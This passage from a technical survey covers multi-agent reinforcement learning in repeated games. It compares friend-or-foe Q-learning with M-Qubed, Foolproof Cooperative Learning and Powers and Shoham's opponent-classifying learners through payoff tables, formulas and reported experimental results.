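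Random failures in the environment can partly make up for this. When Bab and Brafman made 40% of moves in the first game fail at random, friend-learners with and without the shared order did almost equally well.

Shared conventions also work only if the partner follows them. Rmax, which assumes that any joint action it has rarely tried gives the maximum reward, found the best policy in every trial of both games when both players used it, but did badly when paired with a different learner. Friend-Q worked best with a partner running OAL (optimal adaptive learning), which samples recent joint actions and favours a best one that the players already seem to be using. In the first game with unreliable moves, this pair averaged 4.7 points a step, close to the roughly 5 that learners of the same kind achieved. In the second, it averaged only 2.3, compared with 3.8 for learners of the same kind.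 Bab and Brafman still recommend friend-Q when the partner's way of coordinating is unknown, because friend-Q assumes so little about how the partner coordinates.

### When convergence and payoff disagree

Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*, compared friend-Q with Nash-Q and an algorithm of their own called ON-SGSP. One test was a repeated game with a single state and these payoffs:

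| | Other player picks 1 | Other player picks 2 | Other player picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner picks 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Learner picks 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Learner picks 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

If both players pick 3, each gets its highest possible payoff, so the friend values are correct. But five of the nine joint actions pay the learner 1, five pay the other player 1, and only one pays both players 1. A friend-learner that looks only at its own rewards has no reason to prefer that one.

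The paper's results for friend-Q are inconsistent. In the table, 60 of 100 runs ended with both players picking 3, and the other 40 oscillated or settled on something that wasn't an equilibrium. But according to the text, most runs ended outside equilibrium. The table is more credible, because its figures add up to 100 for every algorithm and the introduction mentions only a "significant number" of failures.

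Nash-Q reached an equilibrium in 5 runs, while ON-SGSP did so in all 100. However, 99 of those 100 runs ended in the game's other equilibrium, in which both players choose 1 or 2 by tossing a coin and average 0.5 each. Friend-learners reached their equilibrium in 60% of runs and got 1 each. In the other 40%, they still averaged at least 0.5 per player, because the two payoffs add up to at least 1 in every round, whatever the players do. Once play had settled, friend-learners therefore averaged at least 0.8 per player across all runs (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5), compared with about 0.505 for ON-SGSP, even though they reached an equilibrium less often.

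Prasad and colleagues didn't run foe-Q, because solving a linear programme at every step would have taken too long. Under foe-Q's formula, a foe-learner would also have chosen between 1 and 2 with equal probability, guaranteeing an average of 0.5.

In the second test, two players on a 30-by-30 grid get the same reward, which is higher the closer together they are. Friend-learners settled down after about 30,000 rounds, too few to have visited even 4% of the game's 810,000 states. They had learned to go to one corner of the grid and stay within an eight-by-eight area. ON-SGSP needed about 20 million rounds but brought the players within a four-by-four area. The friend label was right for this game, but the learners settled down before they had seen enough of it.

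### Foe-learners that miss their guarantee

Bad exploration can also undermine the foe guarantee. Bab and Brafman tested foe-Q in three constant-sum games. In the first, an attacker tries to get past a defender on a three-by-three grid, and the two share 40 points each round. With correct play on both sides, the attacker averages 21.36 points. Two foe-learners came within 0.5 of that average in the first million rounds, but the attacker's policy was still flawed after four million.

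The flaws mattered more when a foe-learning attacker faced a different kind of learner, an Rmax defender. The attacker did well for the first 50,000 to 100,000 rounds, then dropped to about 17 and barely recovered. It would have scored 16.25 if both players had moved at random. An attacker with exact foe values can't average less than 21.36 against any opponent, so the shortfall must come from errors in its estimates. Bab and Brafman attribute these errors to the defender's early exploratory moves, which made poor routes look good. By the time the defender had improved, the attacker was exploring too little and learning too slowly to correct them.

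The second game was designed to mislead learners. It has five rows, and the attacker's reward for getting through rises from 100 in the top row to 200 in the bottom one. Random exploration tends to find the top rows first. From the middle row both players should always move down, but the foe-learning attacker moved up with probability 0.65 and the defender with probability 0.90. Because both had made the same mistake, neither could expose the other's. Starting every estimate at 0 may have contributed, because untried actions then looked unattractive. In the third game, a game of tag with unreliable moves, foe-learners did much better and came close to the correct average within 600,000 rounds.

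Overall, Bab and Brafman preferred the WoLF ("win or learn fast") method for competitive games. It looks for a best response to the opponent's current behaviour and changes its strategy faster when it is doing badly. It lacks the foe guarantee, and they warned that an opponent could play a decoy strategy until WoLF's learning has slowed down, then switch.

Recent work on cautious learning addresses the same two problems, incomplete exploration and hidden weaknesses. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025) covers turn-based games with too many states to explore. The designer lists the opponent policies to guard against, such as rules of thumb from expert players, and includes them in training. Training must continue until play between the listed policies and the learned ones can no longer reach an unvisited state. The learner then has a guarantee only against the listed opponents.

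*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Nash-DQN, which adds an equilibrium calculation to a neural-network version of Q-learning. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium value is the foe value, so the method amounts to minimax-Q with a network in place of the table. On two small, randomly generated games, trained challengers gained much less against Nash-DQN than against several methods based on self-play. But the challengers lost even to an exact equilibrium strategy, against which a perfect challenger would at least break even, so their failure to beat a policy is weak evidence that the policy is safe.

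Littman's 2001 paper also remains a reference for theorists, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites it.

### Is an equilibrium the right target?

Shoham and colleagues criticised Nash-Q's restrictive convergence conditions and also questioned why a learner should aim for an equilibrium at all. A maximin strategy is sensible whoever the other player is, but an equilibrium strategy is a best response only if the others play their equilibrium strategies too. Even if the players could agree on one equilibrium, it is unclear why an equilibrium of a single round should matter to players in a much longer game.

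Foe-Q has a good answer to most of this, because its guarantee needs neither Nash-Q's conditions nor the other players' cooperation.

The point about longer games, however, applies to both labels. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, illustrate it with this repeated game:

| | Other player picks left | Other player picks right |
|---|---|---|
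| **Learner picks up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Learner picks down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

In a single round, down is better for the learner whatever the other player does. A friend-learner chooses down because it could get 4, and a foe-learner chooses down because it is guaranteed at least 2. An adaptive player will respond to either with left, so the learner gets 2 a round. If the learner keeps choosing up instead, that player's best response is right, which gives the learner 3. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning can't be separated from teaching when several players adapt.

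Neither label leads the learner to the better outcome. A foe-learner would have no sign that a better outcome was possible, because its reward of 2 a round exactly matches its learned value.

The 2006 article is less critical of the existing algorithms than the 2003 survey. It credits this research with success in zero-sum and common-interest games, and describes the games in which friend-or-foe Q-learning and Nash-Q reach an equilibrium as a slight generalisation of those two classes. But it still questions why researchers look at whether play converges instead of at the players' payoffs. Prasad and colleagues' results show how much that choice can matter.

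### Checks and symptoms

- **Before training, if all the payoffs are known:** look for a coordination or an adversarial equilibrium. Without one, neither label's value has to match an equilibrium payoff. If several joint actions tie for best, give the players a common rule for choosing among them.
- **Rewards well below the friend value:** see how the other player is doing. If it is losing out too, as in the grid collisions, the likely problem is coordination. If it gains whenever the learner loses, the label is probably wrong.
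- **Rewards well above the foe value:** the other player isn't doing its worst, and a less cautious strategy might earn more. Rewards equal to the foe value don't prove that the label is right.
- **Rewards that stay below the foe value:** the estimates are wrong, or the learner isn't following the strategy they imply. Count how often each joint action has occurred in each state.
- **Very quick convergence, or different results from one run to the next:** the learners may not have explored enough together.
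- **Good results only against a copy of the learner:** freeze the policy and train new challengers of several kinds against it.

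## Cooperating when interests partly conflict

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner defects whether it classifies the other player as a friend or a foe. Suppose it gets 3 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. A friend-learner values a round at the highest payoff, 4, so it defects and expects the other player to cooperate. A foe-learner chooses the action with the best worst case. Defecting guarantees 1 point, cooperating guarantees only 0, and no mixture of the two guarantees more than 1, so it also defects and expects 1. Any two of these learners therefore get 1 point each per round, although both could have had 3.

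The foe-learner at least predicts its reward correctly, because mutual defection is an adversarial equilibrium, while the friend-learner's prediction is off by 3 points a round. No joint action gives both players 4, so the game has no coordination equilibrium, and a self-interested player has no reason to act as the friend formula assumes.

Littman's definition of "friend" is also one-sided. A friend maximises the learner's payoff, which in this game means cooperating while the learner defects and getting 0 every round. The friend's own payoff does not appear in the formula. Two friend-learners both defect, because each chooses its action as if the other will cooperate.

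Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, compared both assumptions with a form of cooperation backed by threats. In their grid version of the dilemma, each player can head for a shared goal in the centre, two steps away, which only one of them can reach. Or it can head for a private goal at the side, three steps away. Both score if both go to the side, but going to the centre is better for each player whatever the other does. A goal is worth 100 points, a step usually costs 1, and after every step the round has a 5% chance of stopping. These are the average scores per player in the dilemma and four other grid games:

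| Game | Both assume a foe | Both assume a friend | Cooperation backed by threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0.0 | 45.7 | 82.8 |
| Chicken | 43.7 | 42.7 | 83.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 46.5 | 46.0 | 88.8 |
| Compromise | 0.0 | −20.0 | 78.7 |
| Asymmetric | 0.0 | −200.0 | 37.2 |

The players knew the rules and payoffs in advance, so their low scores come from their assumptions, not slow learning. In the dilemma, both kinds of player race for the centre. The loser stops if it assumes a foe but keeps pushing if it assumes a friend, because it expects the winner to step aside. The extra steps lower its score by about half a point on average. In the compromise game, neither player can score unless one makes way, and two players that assume a friend push against each other until the round stops, after 20 steps on average. Munoz de Cote and Littman conclude that the friend assumption did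 "uniformly badly", but it did much better than the foe assumption in the coordination game.

Their algorithm uses both friend and foe calculations. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, it would first find each player's security value, which is 1. It would then solve the game once as if both players served the learner, which gives payoffs of 4 and 0, and once as if both served the other player, which gives 0 and 4. Next, it would count both players' payoffs equally and find that the best joint play is mutual cooperation, with a total of 6 instead of 4. Each player gains the same amount over its security value, so the search stops there. Finally, each player threatens to switch to the strategy that holds the other's payoff down to the security value if the other departs from the plan.

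Such threats can work because the game repeats. According to the folk theorem, players who care enough about the future can sustain any achievable average payoffs above their security values as an equilibrium of the repeated game. Self-interested players can therefore cooperate in the dilemma, provided that each player's next move depends on what the other has done.

### Why memory doesn't help

A natural fix would be to let a friend-or-foe learner remember the last round. Suppose the state is now the previous joint action, so that the game has four states. After the players choose $a$ and $b$, the next state is simply $(a,b)$, and the learned values satisfy

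$$Q(s,a,b) = r(a,b) + \gamma V(a,b)$$

The old state $s$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the learner ends up with the same table for all four states and defects in each of them. With a discount factor of 0.9, every state is worth 40 under the friend label and 10 under the foe label.

Memory makes no difference because both formulas use a fixed assumption about how the other player will respond. A friend-learner assumes that a player it has just defected on will cooperate next time, while a foe-learner allows for defection even by a player that has cooperated a thousand times in a row.

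This mistake greatly reduces the learner's payoff against tit-for-tat, which copies the learner's previous move. Steady cooperation earns 3 a round, worth 30 in total at this discount factor. Steady defection earns 4 once and then 1 a round, worth 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation is worth 4 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 28.3, still less than 30. Cooperating is best for any discount factor above 1/3. Crandall, Ahmed and Goodrich, in *Learning in Repeated Games with Minimal Information*, classify tit-for-tat as a teaching strategy because it gives the other player a higher payoff for cooperating than for defecting. A learner can benefit from this teaching only if its estimates reflect how the other player responds.

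Ordinary Q-learning with a one-round memory does register this. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that it can lead two copies of a learner from constant defection to cooperation. Each copy keeps one value for each of its own actions after each possible previous round. The starting values have to be optimistic, though within limits. For the payoffs used here and a discount factor of 0.9, these would do:

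| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **After mutual defection** | 15 | 20 |
| **After mutual cooperation** | 25 | 28 |

At first both copies defect, and the value of defecting after mutual defection falls from 20 towards its true level of 10. When it drops below 15, both try cooperating. After mutual cooperation, defecting still looks better, so they defect again. As they alternate, the value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards about 19.5, its true level under this alternation. Once it drops below 25, they keep cooperating, and the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation climbs to 30. They have learned Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

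The proven result also holds with high probability for learners that occasionally explore, if the exploration and learning rates are small enough. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, cooperation disappeared when the learners explored on 20% of their moves. Bertrand and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Q-learners without memory have no fully cooperative equilibrium in this game.

The main weakness is that both copies read from a single table. Without exploration, they always make the same move, so neither faces a partner that defects while it cooperates. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which learners with separate tables still cooperated most of the time, but the proof doesn't cover such learners. They also call this cooperation collusion, because they are interested in software that sets prices. If two sellers' programs learn to cooperate, their customers pay more.

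### One set of payoffs, three games

So far, the learner has known what kind of game it is in. Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, use a small example to show that a learner can't work this out from its own rewards. The learner chooses between A and B, and the other player between C and D:

| Joint action | Learner's payoff | Other's payoff if competitive | Other's payoff if common-interest | Other's payoff if interests partly conflict |
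|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A and D | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B and C | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| B and D | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The learner's payoffs, its friend value of 1 and its foe value of 0.3 are the same in all three games, and either label leads it to choose A. That is the right choice in the competitive game, where it can't expect more than 0.3, and in the common-interest game, where A and D give both players 1. But the third game is a prisoner's dilemma in which A and C are the defecting moves. A learner that always plays A in that game will probably get 0.3 a round, whereas B and D would have given it 0.7.

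Watching the other player helps only a little. A player that follows only its own interest in each round picks C in both the competitive game and the dilemma. To tell these games apart, the learner would have to play B for a while, which would lower its payoff by 0.3 a round, and see whether the other player switches to D.

### Three properties and a measure of compromise

Crandall and Goodrich argue that a learner in this position needs three properties. Security means that its long-run average payoff never falls below its security value, whatever the game and whoever the other player is. Coordination means that it gets close to the best available payoff in common-interest games. Cooperation means that it reaches a good compromise or better in games where interests partly conflict. Claims about the last two properties have to specify the partners, because no learner can force an unwilling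 player to cooperate.

Their benchmark for a good compromise is the Nash bargaining solution. Of all the average payoffs that the players could achieve together, it picks those that maximise the product of the players' gains over their security values. The level of compromise compares the learner's actual average $\bar v$ with its payoff in that solution, $v_{\text{NBS}}$, and with its security value $v_{\text{sec}}$:

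$$\ell = \frac{\bar v - v_{\text{sec}} + 1}{v_{\text{NBS}} - v_{\text{sec}} + 1}$$

Crandall and Goodrich scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so the level lies between 0 and 2, and 1 means that the learner gets exactly its bargaining payoff. Their prisoner's dilemma pays 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection, 1 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. The bargaining solution is mutual cooperation, so the formula becomes $(\bar v + 0.8)/1.4$. Mutual defection gives a level of about 0.71, always exploiting a cooperator gives 1.29, and always being exploited gives 0.57. The added 1s prevent division by zero in games where the bargaining solution is no better than the security value, but they also compress the scale, so a learner at 0.71 in this game gets only a third of its bargaining payoff.

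By these standards, Crandall and Goodrich credit friend-or-foe Q-learning with security and with coordination between copies of itself, but not with cooperation. They also say it needs to know the other player's payoffs or the type of game. The two favourable judgements are somewhat generous. Only the foe label gives security, since a friend-learner in the matching game can get 0 for ever. Copies can also fail to coordinate, as Greenwald and Hall's friend-learners did when they collided on every move in a grid game that suited their label. The prisoner's dilemma makes the judgement on cooperation hard to dispute. Of the 13 kinds of learner compared, only Manipulator, an algorithm by Powers and Shoham, has all three properties, and it needs to know everyone's payoffs.

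### How M-Qubed works

Crandall and Goodrich designed M-Qubed (short for "max or minimax Q-learning") to have all three properties without that knowledge. The learner knows its own payoff table and sees what the other player does, but not what the other player earns. It takes the previous joint action as its state and keeps a value $Q(s,a)$ for each of its own actions. With $\pi(s',a')$ as its probability of playing $a'$ in the next state, it updates

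$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(s',a')\,Q(s',a')\Big]$$

This differs from ordinary Q-learning only in that the learner values the next state by how it will actually act there, which may include randomising, rather than by its best action. The formula does not require any assumption about whether the other player is helpful or hostile.

Three tendencies, which Crandall and Goodrich call biases, then determine how the learner plays. The best-response bias leads it to take the action with the highest value in the current state, if that value is higher than what it could guarantee by playing safe forever. With their discount factor of 0.95, safe play in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 0.2/0.05 = 4. If no action looks better than safe play, the learner uses its maximin strategy, as a foe-learner would.

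The cautious bias protects the learner when its action values are wrong. The learner keeps a running total of how far its rewards have fallen short of its security value, and the designer sets a limit on this loss. The cautious rule takes the highest-valued action until the loss reaches the limit, then plays the maximin strategy permanently.

The learner mixes the two rules. If its current loss is $L$ and the limit is $L_{\text{tol}}$, it follows the cautious rule with probability

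$$\beta = \left(\frac{L}{L_{\text{tol}}}\right)^{10}$$

and the best-response rule otherwise. At half the limit this probability is about 0.001, and at 90% of the limit it is about 0.35. Once the loss has reached the limit, $\beta$ stays at 1. As written, the gradual mixing adds little safety, because below the limit the cautious rule still takes the highest-valued action, even when the best-response rule would already have switched to maximin. The real protection is the limit itself.

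The optimistic bias comes from the starting values. Every value begins at 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, as if each action led to the highest payoff forever. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 12 and permanent mutual defection 4, so every value the learner tests falls. The values for mutual defection fall furthest, which makes cooperation worth trying. The search ends when the learner finds a way of playing that delivers at least as much as its highest remaining value. If it hasn't recently visited a state with one of the highest values, it makes an occasional random move in case it is stuck.

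A friend-learner is also optimistic, but its optimism is built into its formula, so it doesn't fade with experience as M-Qubed's does.

The security proof has two cases. If the loss never reaches the limit, the learner's total shortfall is always less than $L_{\text{tol}}$. If the loss does reach the limit, the last round before the switch can overshoot it by at most $v_{\text{sec}}$, and after that the maximin strategy prevents any further expected loss. Either way, the learner's expected average after $t$ rounds is at least

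$$v_{\text{sec}} - \frac{L_{\text{tol}} + v_{\text{sec}}}{t}$$

and the fraction shrinks to zero as the game goes on. This holds even against a player that knows the learner's current strategy, as long as it can't predict the outcome of the learner's randomising. In rock-paper-scissors against such a player, M-Qubed's payoff started near 0 and took about 3,500 rounds to reach the security value of 0.5.

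In the prisoner's dilemma, the maximin strategy is to defect, so a learner that reaches its limit will defect forever, even if the other player later becomes willing to cooperate. A run of bad luck can also push the learner to its limit. A higher limit makes this less likely but lets a hostile player take more.

### Self-play and tournaments

Two M-Qubed learners usually find a good compromise. In nine of ten games, each lasting 300,000 rounds, their average level of compromise was close to 1. In the tenth, players can earn only by taking turns, which the learners learned to do once they could remember more than one round. When Crandall and Goodrich replaced the optimistic starting values with random ones, M-Qubed did worse than any other variant they tried.

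Crandall and Goodrich (2005) introduced an earlier version of the M-Qubed algorithm in *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games*. They report that two M-Qubed learners always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma after training. In a three-action game whose one-round equilibrium gives each player an average payoff of 1/3, the learners took turns winning and got 1/2 each.

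A learner's success with a copy of itself is weak evidence of how it will do with strangers, so Crandall and Goodrich also held tournaments among 17 algorithms. They had each algorithm play 300,000 rounds against every algorithm, including itself, in each of 12 games, and repeated this 50 times. M-Qubed had the highest average payoff, 0.616, ahead of 0.600 for Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and 0.586 for CoLF, a learner designed for social dilemmas. M-Qubed also came first in randomly generated games of all three types, and its lead was largest where interests partly conflict (0.828 against 0.805 for the runner-up).

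Some individual results were weaker than these averages suggest. M-Qubed won the round-robin tournament in the prisoner's dilemma with just 0.301, much closer to the 0.2 of mutual defection than to the 0.6 of mutual cooperation. Most of its opponents evidently never learned to cooperate with it. It also did badly in games where a stubborn player can force the other to give way. One such game has two good outcomes. The first is worth 1 to the learner and 0.5 to the other player, and the second reverses these values. M-Qubed came eleventh in this game with 0.666, while fictitious play, which responds to how often the other player has chosen each action, won with 0.938.

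In a second set of tournaments, successful algorithms spread through a population over 1,000 generations. M-Qubed ended with the largest average share of the population over the 12 games, 34.2%, but it had only 1.4% in the prisoner's dilemma. A satisficing learner made up the other 98.6%. It repeats its last action as long as the payoff meets an aspiration level that adjusts over time. This learner has no security guarantee, but it cooperates well with copies of itself, and it meets more of them as it spreads.

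M-Qubed had the opposite problem in random constant-sum games. It spread at first by exploiting weak opponents, but it had died out by about the thousandth generation. Against the strong opponents that remained, its attempts to compromise kept lowering its payoffs slightly. Crandall and Goodrich suggest lowering the loss limit when the game is known to be constant-sum, so correctly labeling opponents as foes would have helped.

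The tournaments included only algorithms that don't need to know the other player's payoffs, which ruled out friend-or-foe Q-learning. Crandall and colleagues later developed a variant of M-Qubed that doesn't need to see the other player's actions either. It uses its own last action and reward as its state and drops the maximin strategy. In a tournament among 11 algorithms, it averaged 0.360 in the prisoner's dilemma, just behind the winner's 0.361. *Learning Successful Strategies in Repeated General-Sum Games* (Crandall, 2005) extended the original M-Qubed to stochastic games, including grid versions of the prisoner's dilemma and soccer.

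### Cooperation with a threat of punishment

M-Qubed is provably secure, but the evidence that it cooperates is only experimental. *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) presents a learner that provably cooperates with its copies and makes exploitation unprofitable. These guarantees require much stronger assumptions, namely that all players see each other's actions and rewards and that the cooperating players can communicate.

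With two players, the learner keeps five tables. One estimates the best total payoff the players can achieve together. Each player also has two tables, one estimating what that player could gain by defecting while the other cooperates, and one estimating the lowest payoff the other could hold it to. The cooperative table adds up both players' rewards, while a friend-learner's table counts only its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the largest total is 6, from mutual cooperation, but a friend-learner prefers the 4 it gets from exploiting the other player.

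By default the learners cooperate. If the best total favours one role over another, they rotate the roles so that everyone gets the same average. When player $j$ defects, the others punish it for a number of rounds given by

$$K_j = \left\lceil \frac{V^d_j - V^c_j}{V^c_j - V^r_j} \right\rceil$$

where $V^d_j$ is its payoff from defecting, $V^c_j$ its payoff from cooperating, $V^r_j$ its payoff under punishment, and the brackets mean rounding up. With the payoffs used here, that is (4 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 0.5, rounded up to one round. The defector gets 4 and then 1, a total of 5, when it could have had 6.

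Jacq and colleagues found in practice that adding one more round of punishment made the learner considerably more robust. Their version of the dilemma shows why the formula can be too lenient. Players get −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 for exploiting a cooperator. The formula again gives one round of punishment, which leaves the defector with a total of −2 over the two rounds, the same as if it had cooperated, so it is no worse off for defecting.

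The algorithm is provably a learning equilibrium, meaning that no player can raise its long-run average by switching to another learning algorithm while the others keep using this one. The proof covers only symmetric games, in which the players could swap places without changing anything. Symmetry ensures that an equal share of the best total is never less than a player's security value, the amount it can secure alone, so cooperating is at least as good as being punished. In an asymmetric game, the best total might leave one player with less than its security value, and the threat of punishment would not make that player cooperate.

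In experiments with four matrix games and four grid games, neither Q-learning nor a policy-gradient learner did better against Jacq and colleagues' algorithm than a copy of the algorithm did. The same held in a three-player game about dividing a cake, where a Q-learner facing two copies of the algorithm learned to share and got a third of the cake. Jacq and colleagues didn't test friend-or-foe Q-learning, but they expect it to be about as robust against selfish players. In their view, their algorithm can resume cooperation when the other player stops defecting, while a foe-learner remains defensive.

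The guarantee also depends on everyone knowing what counts as a defection. A learner that explores will sometimes make a selfish move by accident. The cooperating players therefore share the random seed that decides when they explore, and they don't punish moves made at those times. Without communication, a player would have to judge from behaviour alone whether a harmful move was an experiment or the start of an exploitative strategy. The proof doesn't cover players who defect together, but Jacq and colleagues suggest that the others could treat such a group as a single opponent and punish it for longer.

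## Recognising an opponent's class from repeated play

A friend-or-foe learner is told by its designer whether the other player is a friend or a foe, and the learners in Foolproof Cooperative Learning need a shared random seed to tell an accidental defection from an attack. A learner without such help can judge the other player only by its moves. If the game repeats, the learner can use those moves to infer which class of strategies the other player is using.

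### Three requirements

No learner can find a best response to every possible opponent. If the other player's next move can depend in any way on everything that has happened so far, its past moves may reveal nothing about its future ones, because no complete history ever occurs twice. Powers and Shoham therefore let the designer choose a target class of opponents. Their 2004 criteria require three things of the learner, each to within a small margin $\varepsilon$:

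- **Targeted optimality:** against any member of the target class, it earns as much as the best response would.
- **Compatibility:** against a copy of itself, it earns at least its payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium that remains after discarding those that another equilibrium improves on (better for one player and no worse for the other).
- **Safety:** against anyone at all, it earns its security value.

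The learner may fail with a small probability $\delta$, and the time it needs may grow only polynomially as $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ shrink.

These are requirements on payoffs. Earlier criteria by Bowling and Veloso had asked the learner to settle on a fixed strategy, which Powers and Shoham thought hard to justify. One of their examples is the game of Chicken:

| | Other player dares | Other player yields |
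|---|---|---|
| **Learner dares** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Learner yields** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

Two players who take turns daring average 2.5 each. Two players who both use the same fixed mix can't average more than about 2.08.

The compatibility requirement is weaker than it sounds. In the original version of the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent meet it even if they defect forever, although each gets 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

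### Testing for a stationary opponent

The 2004 algorithm, MetaStrategy, targets stationary opponents, but it begins by trying to lead with BullyMixed, the fixed mix of actions that would earn it the most if the other player learned to respond as well as possible. In Chicken, this means always daring, because an adaptive player will learn to yield and the learner will get 4. In the up-or-down game that Shoham and colleagues used to illustrate teaching, always choosing up earned 3 a round from an adaptive player. BullyMixed chooses up only slightly more than a third of the time. The other player's best response is still to choose right, and the learner averages almost 3.67 a round.

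In the next period, whenever the learner's recent average payoff is below what bullying should earn, it switches with some probability from bullying to a best response to the moves it has seen. The randomness helps when two copies of the learner meet. In Chicken, both dare and get 0 until one happens to give way. The other then starts getting 4 and has no reason to switch.

The learner now compares how often the other player chose each action in the opening period with how often it has done so recently. If the frequencies are nearly the same, the learner treats the player as stationary and permanently adopts a best response to those frequencies. If they have changed and bullying is working, it keeps bullying. Otherwise, it responds to the other player's recent moves and updates its response every round. Whichever strategy it chooses, it keeps checking its average payoff, and plays its maximin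 strategy for a while if the average drops too far below the security value.

Powers and Shoham proved that MetaStrategy meets their three criteria after a number of rounds proportional to $1/(\varepsilon^3\delta)$, so halving the margin $\varepsilon$ requires eight times as many rounds.

The stationarity test can misclassify a player that reacts to the learner, because the learner's own play may vary too little to trigger the reaction. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response to any fixed mix is to defect, so BullyMixed always defects. Tit-for-tat responds by defecting in every round after the first. Its action frequencies barely change, so MetaStrategy classifies it as stationary and keeps defecting, and both players get a payoff of 1 per round.

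Powers and Shoham also ran a tournament on games from GAMUT, a software suite that generates many kinds of game. MetaStrategy, six other learning algorithms and four fixed strategies played each other. Each match lasted 200,000 rounds, of which only the last 20,000 counted. MetaStrategy did better than any other entrant against every opponent except itself. Another entrant, JointQ-Max, was in effect a friend-learner. Powers and Shoham plotted scores for only the most successful entrants, which did not include JointQ-Max.

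The exception arose because MetaStrategy always yields to a bully. In Chicken, it gets 1 point while BullyMixed gets 4, so BullyMixed earned more against MetaStrategy than a second copy of MetaStrategy did. But targeted optimality requires yielding here, because a player that always dares is stationary and the best response to it is to yield, which earns 1 point instead of 0.

Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) point out in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* that the safety requirement leads to the same problem. A safe learner has to average at least 1 against a player that always dares, and can do so only by yielding. Anyone who knows this can dare forever and get 4. Two safe learners therefore can't form a learning equilibrium in Chicken, because at least one would gain by switching to constant daring. Foolproof Cooperative Learning does form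 learning equilibria in symmetric games such as this one, but it isn't safe, because it has to dare to punish a player that dares, and then it gets 0.

### Opponents with a memory

In 2005, Powers and Shoham extended the approach to opponents whose actions depend on the last $k$ rounds. Their algorithm, Manipulator, counts the opponent's actions separately for each possible recent history. It then looks for the repeating cycle of its own actions that would earn the most, which against tit-for-tat is to cooperate every round.

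Manipulator also opens differently, replacing BullyMixed with a version of Littman and Stone's Godfather strategy. Godfather picks a deal that gives both players more than their security values and plays its side of it. If the other player breaks the deal, Godfather holds that player to its security value until it complies again. When the deal is mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather is the same as tit-for-tat. Manipulator's version may also randomise, which allows less equal deals. For instance, it could cooperate only half the time as long as the other player always cooperates. It would then average 3.5 and leave the other player 1.5, which is still better for that player than mutual defection.

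Exploration is riskier against opponents with a memory. Suppose the other player either always cooperates or plays the grim strategy, which cooperates until the learner defects once and then defects forever. The learner can't tell which strategy it is facing without defecting, but a single defection against grim rules out cooperation for the rest of the game, so no learner can do as well as possible against both. Powers and Shoham suggest either excluding such unforgiving opponents from the target class or comparing the learner only with what it could still achieve after exploring. The 2007 paper uses the second option.

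Exploration can also take a very long time. With two actions per player, there are $4^k$ possible histories of length $k$, which is 4 for one round of memory and over a million for ten. Some reactions are also rare. Powers and Shoham describe an opponent that, after defecting, returns to cooperation with only a small probability each time the learner cooperates. If this probability is 1%, the learner has to cooperate for about 100 rounds on average, getting 0 each time, before the opponent responds and can be distinguished from a player that always defects.

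In tests on GAMUT games, Manipulator had the highest average payoff across opponents in nearly every game, and the highest when playing a copy of itself. Godfather beat it in the prisoner's dilemma because Godfather doesn't explore, which makes its strategy clearer to the other player, and because it waits longer for that player to adapt. This persistence lowered Godfather's payoff in games where it needed to adapt. Manipulator did less well in strongly competitive games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the players have no deal to make.

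The 2007 paper generalises these algorithms. Its criterion, guarded optimality, covers any number of players, who may be copies of the learner, members of the target class or neither. With two players, it is equivalent to the 2004 criteria except for a stricter rule for copies. Their average payoffs must be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for one copy without being worse for the other. This rules out mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, which the 2004 criteria allowed.

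To meet the criterion, Powers and colleagues build learners from five parts, which learn a best response, coordinate with copies of the learner, secure the maximin value, signal and teach. Copies recognise each other by a signal in which each plays one action for a fixed number of rounds and then another for the same number. If each phase lasts ten rounds, a player choosing between two actions by coin toss would produce the signal only about once in a million attempts. Another program could imitate the signal, so the learner keeps monitoring its own payoffs. If they fall below what the agreed plan should deliver, it reclassifies the other player as uncooperative and secures its maximin value.

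Recognising copies clearly improved results. In two-player games with payoffs between −1 and 1, two copies of the version for stationary opponents averaged 0.496 each, compared with 0.400 for two ordinary Q-learners. A version for opponents with a memory, which starts by teaching with a Godfather strategy, did better than all its rivals in nearly every two-player game. Allowing for two rounds of memory instead of one improved its results only slightly and made training take much longer.

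### Gaps between the classes

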